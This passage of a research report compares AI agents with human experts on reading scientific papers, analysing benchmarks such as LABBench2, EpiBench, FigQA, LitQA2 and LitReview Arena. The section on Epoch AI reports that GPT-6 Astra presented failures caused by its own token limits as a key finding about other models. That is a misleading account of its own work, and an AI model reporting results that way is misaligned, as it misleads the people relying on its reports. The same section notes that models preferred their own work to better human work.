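This calculation is only an illustration. The scores come from biology questions and from more than one model, and a citation in paper A makes paper B easier to find than a description would. The calculation also assumes that success on one part doesn't affect success on the other. Still, it shows that reading the chart can be a bigger obstacle than finding paper B. Misreading the chart lowers the chance of success by more than 30 points, and having to find paper B lowers it by another 12.

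If both values were in charts and the agent had to find both papers, the chance would fall to $0.426^2 = 18\%$.

### Newer scores on LABBench2

The leaderboard scores are old. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page dates the last LABBench2 update to March 2026, and GPT-5.2 came out in 2025. Later totals are much higher, but they don't show how much the figure scores have improved.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, gives LABBench2 totals of 82.1% for that model, 81.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), a page by the maker of an AI browser, copies a table that Google published on September 2, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 86.2% and Claude Opus 5 scores 84.2%.

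The model card describes the benchmark only as "Biology real-world research tasks" and doesn't name the subsets or the tools. Tabbit notes that the September table doesn't specify tools for LABBench2 either. That makes the totals hard to compare with the leaderboard, where GPT-5.2 averaged 60.9% over 14 of the 15 subsets. Taking the best model's score on each of the 15 subsets would have given an average of 67%. Models may have improved by 15 to 20 points since then, but the newer totals could also cover easier tasks or weight them differently.

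Even if the 86.2% covers all 1,912 tasks equally, it shows little about how well a model answers questions about figures. A model with that score would get about 264 tasks wrong, so it could fail all 101 questions in the retrieval version of FigQA2.

Some published scores cover a single subset. According to a commenter on Hacker News' *System Card* thread, Anthropic's June 2026 system card lists 79.8% for Claude Mythos 5 on LABBench2's patent questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, an older model, has 90.9% on the leaderboard's patent subset, so the tools or other conditions probably differed. Current models very likely find and read figures better than GPT-5.2 did, but measuring the improvement would require separate scores on the three versions, all with the same tools.

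### Where EpiBench agents first go wrong

LABBench2 can't test whether an agent holds on to evidence and combines it, because each question stands alone. EpiBench's linked questions can.

Dong and colleagues used four main labels for the earliest mistake in a failed episode. The examples here apply their definitions to the 62-against-58 problem:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent opens another paper by the authors of paper B |
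| Perception | It opens the right table but takes 55, the F1-score, for the accuracy |
| Reading memory | It found 58 earlier but later uses a number from another paper in its place |
| Reasoning | It has 62 and 58 but divides by the wrong one |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking failed mainly because of retrieval errors. GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had larger shares of perception and reasoning errors, and GPT-5.2 also had a larger share of memory errors than other models.

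If an agent opens the wrong paper at the start, the episode counts as a retrieval error, whatever mistakes the agent makes afterwards. Dong and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 more often reaches the stage where memory matters because it is better at collecting evidence, so its memory isn't necessarily worse. A better search tool would also help Gemini 2.5 Pro less than its share of retrieval errors suggests, because some of the repaired episodes would fail at a later step.

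In another test, Dong and colleagues removed the tool that searches for passages within a paper, with mixed and generally small effects. The agents could still read the parsed text, so this shows only that these agents didn't depend much on the search tool, not that finding the right passage is unimportant.

### Right at the end after going wrong earlier

In hard episodes, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the earlier questions to 49.2% on the final ones, while in easy episodes it fell only from 91.3% to 77.8%. Agents seem able to gather evidence but unable to put it together.

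The other models complicate this picture. An episode succeeds only if every answer in it is correct, so subtracting the successful episodes from the correct final answers gives the number of times an agent got the final question right after at least one earlier mistake. The results for hard episodes are:

| Model | Earlier questions correct | Final questions correct | Correct after an earlier mistake |
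|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 32 of 65 (49%) | 13 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.5% | 32 of 65 (49%) | 15 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 74.7% | 33 of 65 (51%) | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3% | 30 of 65 (46%) | 25 |
| Grok-4.1 | 51.1% | 25 of 63 (40%) | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 49.8% | 25 of 49 (51%) | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 43.8% | 27 of 62 (44%) | 25 |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 20 of 65 (31%) | 20 |

Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct got half of the earlier questions wrong but did as well as GPT-5.2 on the final ones. Across the first seven models, accuracy ranged from 44% to 86% on earlier questions but only from 40% to 51% on final questions. If the final questions depended on the earlier evidence, the agents that collected more of it should have had a much bigger advantage.

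An agent can get an earlier answer wrong even when it has found the evidence. It may open the right chart, misread one bar and later use a different bar correctly. But this probably doesn't explain most of the weaker models' results, because even when they answered correctly, they often hadn't opened the required figures. They probably reached some final answers from prior knowledge of these classic papers, or by ruling out implausible options.

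Giving each model the final question alone, with no earlier questions and no tools, would show how much its score depends on the collected evidence. If the models still answered 30% correctly, a score of 49% with the evidence would overstate their ability to combine it.

The same counts allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.2 answered the final question correctly after getting every earlier one right. The published percentages imply about 4.4 earlier questions per hard episode. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5.2 would have answered all of them correctly in about 34 of the 65 episodes ($0.865^{4.4} \approx 0.53$). It also got the final question right in 19 of those, or 56%. If mistakes cluster in some episodes, as they usually do, the true figure would be lower. So even when it had made no earlier mistakes, GPT-5.2 probably failed close to half of the hard final questions or more.

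### Should the agent be allowed to reopen a paper?

EpiBench turns off all tools for final questions that test the reuse of evidence. When Dong and colleagues left the tools on, final-question accuracy and the episode success rate rose substantially. They conclude that reusing and integrating evidence from memory is a main bottleneck.

The improvement shows that the ban lowers scores, but memory is only one possible reason. Tools could help with memory by letting the agent fetch evidence it already had, which puts that evidence right next to the final question instead of far back in a long record. They could also let the agent collect a figure it had never opened, or look at a chart again and correct a misreading.

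EpiBench's memory stores evidence in chronological order and has no step that deletes it, so the agent has to find the right items in a long history. A harness that sorted this history by paper and figure, or had the agent write a short note about each value, might raise the same model's score.

The instructions may also make the ban harder on agents than it needs to be. They discourage redundant operations and allow the agent to extract only one image per response. The general part of the prompt doesn't mention the ban, so the agent learns of it only with the final question. An agent that follows these instructions has little reason to save a figure that the current question doesn't need.

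There is a good argument for banning tools on the final question, because an agent that had them could ignore everything it had gathered and search again, which would make the question another test of retrieval. Searching again also takes time and costs money, and an agent that can't build on its own findings will struggle with longer projects. Human experts scored high on the final questions, so the episodes are solvable, but people can take notes or remember a chart they have studied, and neither depends on the harness.

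The score without tools is therefore best read as a test of a model together with one memory design. The score with tools is more relevant for judging how well an agent could do research, because researchers can reopen a paper whenever they like. A large difference between the two scores is still useful to anyone building a harness, since it suggests that better record-keeping could help.

Two further tests would show what causes the difference. The first would let the agent reopen papers it had already found but not search for new ones. If that restored most of the lost accuracy, missing papers would not be the problem. The second would keep the tools off but put every required figure and table directly before the final question. Any remaining failures would then come from reading or combining the evidence.

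### Matching experimental conditions

An agent can find correct scores in two papers and still be wrong to compare them. For example, paper A might report a score of 62 on a dataset's test split after training on extra data, while paper B reports 58 on the validation split without the extra data. The difference between the scores reflects the data as well as the method, but no tool returns an error message when the agent subtracts one from the other.

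Paper A may also report an accuracy of 59 from its own rerun of the older method. The correct answer to a question about the "originally published" accuracy is 58, but 59 is usually the fairer baseline for deciding whether the new method is better, because Paper A ran both methods under the same conditions. A benchmark that always requires the original number can reward an agent for a comparison that a careful researcher would avoid.

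How well an agent can combine evidence from several papers depends on what it recorded from each one. If it notes only that an older method scored 58, it can't check later whether comparing that score with another is fair. It also needs the dataset, split, measure and training data, which may be in a caption, footnote or appendix rather than in the results table.

EpiBench requires agents to align experimental settings across papers, but its scores don't measure how often they fail to do so. An agent that compares results from different data splits would probably get the reasoning error label, which also covers arithmetic mistakes and overlooking a condition in the question. An agent that confuses two sources gets the memory error label.

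LABBench2 tests more directly whether a model can judge if a study is suitable evidence. Laurent and colleagues used 100 systematic reviews in medicine, which list the studies that a panel of experts excluded and why. Each of the 150 questions gives a review's research question and an excluded study, and asks why the experts excluded the study. For example, it might have examined the wrong patients or had an unsuitable design. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on the leaderboard, at 90.0%.

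That is a strong result, and it suggests that models have learned a lot about what makes studies unsuitable. But the model can already tell from the question that something is wrong with the study. In the 62-against-58 problem, the agent isn't told that the two accuracies might not be comparable, so it has to consider that possibility unprompted. A model could explain a known mismatch well and still miss most mismatches it isn't told about.

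The same reviews could support a harder test, since they also list the studies that the experts included. An agent would receive a mix of included and excluded studies and decide which ones belong in the review. For machine learning papers, a benchmark could pair questions about two comparable scores with similar questions about two scores that aren't comparable. The correct answer to the second kind would be "these results can't be compared."

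## On which paper-reading tasks do agents match or beat experts?

Models have outscored experts on multiple-choice questions about single biology figures and beaten the published human score on questions about scientific charts. In 2024, an agent matched biologists at finding facts in papers. In 2026, people were still better at writing literature reviews and at one organisation's research work, although not every study measured the gap directly.

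### Single figures and charts

LAB-Bench FigQA, the predecessor of LABBench2's figure questions, shows a model a figure from a biology paper and asks a multiple-choice question about it. The following scores come from Anthropic's system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. "Tools" refers to Python and an image-cropping program.

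| Model | Card | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 88.9% | 90.7% |

The experts in the original LAB-Bench study scored 77.0%, according to *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the April card. Without tools, Mythos Preview beat them by 2.7 points in April, or about five of the 181 public questions. That lead means little, because the model gained another 2.7 points when Anthropic retested it in June. The 12-point lead with tools is about 22 questions, which chance would rarely produce.

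Cropping and code added 17 points for Opus 4.6 but less than 2 for Mythos 5. One reason may be that Mythos 5 receives sharper images, so it has less need to enlarge parts of them. In another test in the June card, Anthropic shrank images to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5, because the models accept different resolutions.

Researchers may not get these scores in practice. Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, did worse on FigQA because its safety filters flagged some of the biology images.

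Mythos 5 scored 88.9% on CharXiv's reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them, compared with 80.5% for people in 2024. Anthropic found the text of most CharXiv questions and answers in its training data, so it also tested models on rewritten questions to check for memorisation. Mythos Preview scored 85.1% on these and 83.2% on the originals, so memorisation probably explains little of its lead over people.

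Scores on other chart tests are further from the maximum. Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists a score of 73.4% on Chartography, a chart-recognition test, for the company's newest model without tools.

### What "superhuman" meant for PaperQA2

The best-known claim that an agent reads papers better than experts comes from *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues at the research lab FutureHouse tested their agent PaperQA2 on LitQA2, which has 248 multiple-choice questions about biology papers. Each answer is in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The agent had to find the paper itself, collect relevant passages, and then answer or reply that it had too little information.

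Nine people who had a PhD in biology or a related field, or were working towards one, answered subsets of the questions. They had a week and could search the literature online. Skarlinski and colleagues reported two scores:

| | Precision (correct answers out of those attempted) | Accuracy (correct answers out of all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| People | 73.8% | 67.7% |

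Dividing accuracy by precision shows that PaperQA2 attempted about 77% of the questions and the experts about 92%. Out of 100 questions, PaperQA2 would get 66 right and 11 wrong, while the experts would get 68 right and 24 wrong. "Superhuman" on this test therefore meant that PaperQA2 made fewer mistakes by declining more often, not that it found more answers than the experts.

That can still be useful, because a researcher can follow up on a missing answer but may not notice a wrong one. It differs from the result on FigQA, though, where models got more questions right.

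PaperQA2 also wrote short articles about human genes. Biologists checked individual statements and found that the cited sources supported PaperQA2's statements more often than those in the matching Wikipedia articles. So in 2024 an agent could outperform human-written articles on a longer writing task, at least when the task was mainly to collect facts and cite them properly. However, Wikipedia's volunteers were not writing for a test, and a gene article requires much less argument than a review of a research field.

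*LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, with ten runs of each. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on a virology test's text-only questions. Several models matched or beat experts on other benchmarks, including one about planning DNA cloning experiments. On some older benchmarks, scores levelled off well below 100%, which Justen attributes partly to errors in the questions.

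Most of these questions test a model's knowledge and reasoning without giving it a paper to read. The results are good evidence that a lack of biological knowledge no longer holds the best models back, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent can find a number in a supplementary file.

### Literature reviews compared side by side

People did much better than agents in a 2026 comparison of whole literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 people with experience writing AI papers judge pairs of drafts on the same topic. The topics came from published AI surveys with more than 50 citations, and each judge worked on topics from their own area. Judges saw the drafts without names and in random order, and on each of five dimensions they chose the better draft, a tie, or "both bad".

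The project collected about 3,000 judgements of human drafts and nine AI systems. The AI systems beat the human draft on overall usefulness in 208 of 904 matches with a clear winner (23.0%).

Zhao and colleagues also turned the judgements into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model with rating $R_m$ should beat a human draft with rating $R_h$ with probability

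$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_h - R_m)/400}}$$

The table applies this formula to GPT-5.2, the best AI system overall. The last column shows how often two experts gave matching judgements.

| Dimension | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Implied chance that GPT-5.2 wins | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 1787.4 | 1632.8 | 29% | 83% |
| Claim support | 1565.6 | 1536.5 | 46% | 56% |
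| Paper structure | 1502.5 | 1322.4 | 26% | 64% |
| Research suggestions | 1521.5 | 1272.7 | 19% | 56% |
| Overall usefulness | 1668.8 | 1449.1 | 22% | 86% |

Human drafts ranked first on all five dimensions. The gap was smallest on whether citations support the claims, which is close to what PaperQA2 did well. But the experts often disagreed on that dimension, and random disagreement pushes the chance of winning towards 50%, so the true gap could be larger. The gap was widest for research suggestions even though the experts disagreed just as much there, which makes that result more convincing.

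The sizes of these gaps are approximate, and the ratings are more reliable as a ranking. AI drafts won 23.0% of the 904 matches, slightly more than the 22% that the ratings imply for GPT-5.2 alone, even though the matches included much weaker systems, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with a rating of 400. The ratings therefore probably exaggerate the gap between people and the AI systems.

A smaller test suggests that the software around the model matters here too. Open Deep Research, an agent that LangChain built for research reports, was rated 1832.5 for overall usefulness on a subset of the topics, against 1912.2 for human drafts. On structure, the two were only 12 points apart, which implies they were almost evenly matched. This suggests that suitable software can remove much of AI's weakness in organising a field, which Zhao and colleagues conclude is one of the hardest parts for AI.

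In a pilot study on biology topics, humans led by a larger margin. Human drafts were rated 2267 for overall usefulness, and the agents averaged 1594.

The result also depends on the judge. When Zhao and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-235B compare the drafts, it rated GPT-5.2 at 2490 and put the human drafts eighth out of ten, at 310. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced rankings much closer to the experts' (correlations of 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.47 for Qwen). Giving the judges examples of expert decisions raised all three correlations. A claim that AI reviews beat human ones is therefore weak if only a model compared them.

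### A test against a review of 102 articles

The models in LitReview Arena date from 2025. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in July and August 2026. It compared them with a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review had found 102 articles that use the term and sorted them by how much each one discussed it.

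Five tools first searched for the articles and together found 57 different ones. Codex found 42, ChatGPT's Deep Research 40, Gemini's Deep Research 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7.

Most of this shortfall came from lack of access. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 of the articles and Claude Code found 79, using the same prompts. The login gave the agents subscriptions and also got them past websites that had blocked them, so it's unclear from this test which helped more. Before the login, the American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's requests, so it found none of the 11 articles in the society's journals, although these are free to read a year after publication.

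Al Kalbani and colleagues then removed the search problem by giving three tools all 102 PDFs. Each tool filled in a table with one row per article, including a quotation and a judgement about how the article used the term:

| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that matched the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Substantial discussions recognised | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
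| Passing mentions recognised | 18 of 84 | 19 of 84 | 50 of 84 |
| All articles classified correctly | 35% | 36% | 67% |

The tools copied text very well but often mistook a mention of the term for a discussion of it. Labeling every article a passing mention would have scored 82% but missed all 18 important articles. The published review was the answer key, and no other expert classified the articles from scratch, so some of the "errors" could be borderline cases on which two meteorologists would disagree.

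In the third step, the tools synthesized the literature under ten headings. Two experts, including the lead author of the published review, rated each synthesis from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote it.

| | Accuracy, reviewer A | Insight, reviewer A | Accuracy, reviewer B | Insight, reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
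| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, but they disagreed about how good the insight was. Reviewer A gave Claude Code a decent 4.2 for insight. The two gave identical ratings only 24% of the time.

Some of the mistakes would be hard to catch without knowing the subject. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" on a point where the literature had none, despite an instruction in the prompt not to claim a consensus without evidence.

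The low ratings for insight may also reflect the prompt, which, as Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge, had many rules against unsupported statements and didn't ask for interpretation. The reviewers also had no human-written synthesis to rate, and they might have given a cautious one a 2.5 for insight too. The study therefore shows weaknesses in the tools but doesn't measure how far ahead people are.

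The tools did better at suggesting future research. Codex and Claude Code both proposed versions of the published review's main recommendations, such as tracing the source of the air across many events. However, the review came out in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data.

### Research work at Epoch AI

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do parts of the staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Six models attempted them in the October round. Few of the tasks test paper reading, but they show how models handle work with no single correct answer.

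In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the checklist. Epoch would consider handing over the task only if a model met 100%.

GPT-6 Astra made an error that resembles a bad comparison between two papers. It ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, a conclusion that would be wrong even if all its numbers were right.

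In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models for the November round, including two newer ones. None met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they rate about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, much as Qwen did in LitReview Arena.

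No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Before the October results, the team dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the team keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for models.

The standard is also stricter than FigQA's. A model can match an expert who scores 77% on FigQA by scoring 77% itself, but to match an Epoch employee's work it must satisfy the whole checklist. Hong and colleagues don't treat a 65% score as nearly good enough, because someone would still have to find and fix each mistake. For comparing models with people, though, it would help to know how employees' first drafts score.

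### Possible explanations

Models do best when they are given the evidence instead of having to find it. Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.7% on FigQA, which supplies the figures, but only 48.3% on LABBench2's figure questions, where it had to find them using web search and also had a cropping tool. GPT-5.2 scored 24 points lower on LABBench2 when the figure wasn't supplied. If Mythos 5 lost about as much, the other 18 or 19 points of its 42-point drop would come from LABBench2's free-text answer format and harder questions.

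The library login comparison is cleaner evidence because each agent had the same task and prompt with and without the login. Much of an agent's apparent weakness at finding papers can disappear once it has the access a researcher has.

But supplying the evidence doesn't always prevent errors. The three tools in the Spanish plume study had every article and still misclassified many of them. The length of the output can't explain these errors, because the tools only had to give a short classification for each article.

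That result also suggests that whether a question is closed or open doesn't fully determine how well agents do. The tools only had to choose between "substantial" and "passing", yet two of the three got barely a third of the articles right. PaperArena's best agent also trailed people on hard multiple-choice questions. Open answers probably do make questions harder, since PaperArena's gap between agents and people was widest on them. No study here measures this effect directly by giving the same agents and experts the same question in both formats.

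The age of the models explains some of the pattern. With tools, Opus 4.6 scored slightly below the experts on FigQA, while Mythos Preview, tested under the same conditions, scored well above them. LitReview Arena's judges compared drafts by GPT-5.2 and other 2025 models, so the human lead there could have shrunk since then. However, the Spanish plume study and Epoch's tests used models from mid to late 2026 and still found clear weaknesses. Progress has also been uneven. Mythos 5 scored 48.3% on the LABBench2 figure questions, only about 6 points above GPT-5.2's best score when it had to find the paper, although the two developers may have used different tools.

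Human effort is the most difficult explanation to test. The LitQA2 participants had a week to answer someone else's questions. The Spanish plume review was a specialist team's own research project and had passed peer review. If LitReview Arena's human drafts came from the highly cited surveys that supplied its topics, they too took months of work by people with a reputation at stake. Models have beaten people mostly on tests where the people had little time or little reason to care, so differences in human effort could explain some of the difference between tasks.

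None of these studies varied how much effort the humans made, so they can't show how large this effect is. Researchers could test this directly by having specialists write reviews in one day, in one week and with no time limit, and having other experts compare them with agents' drafts on the same topics. If agents beat the one-day reviews but lost to the published ones, their ability would depend much less on the type of task than the current results suggest.
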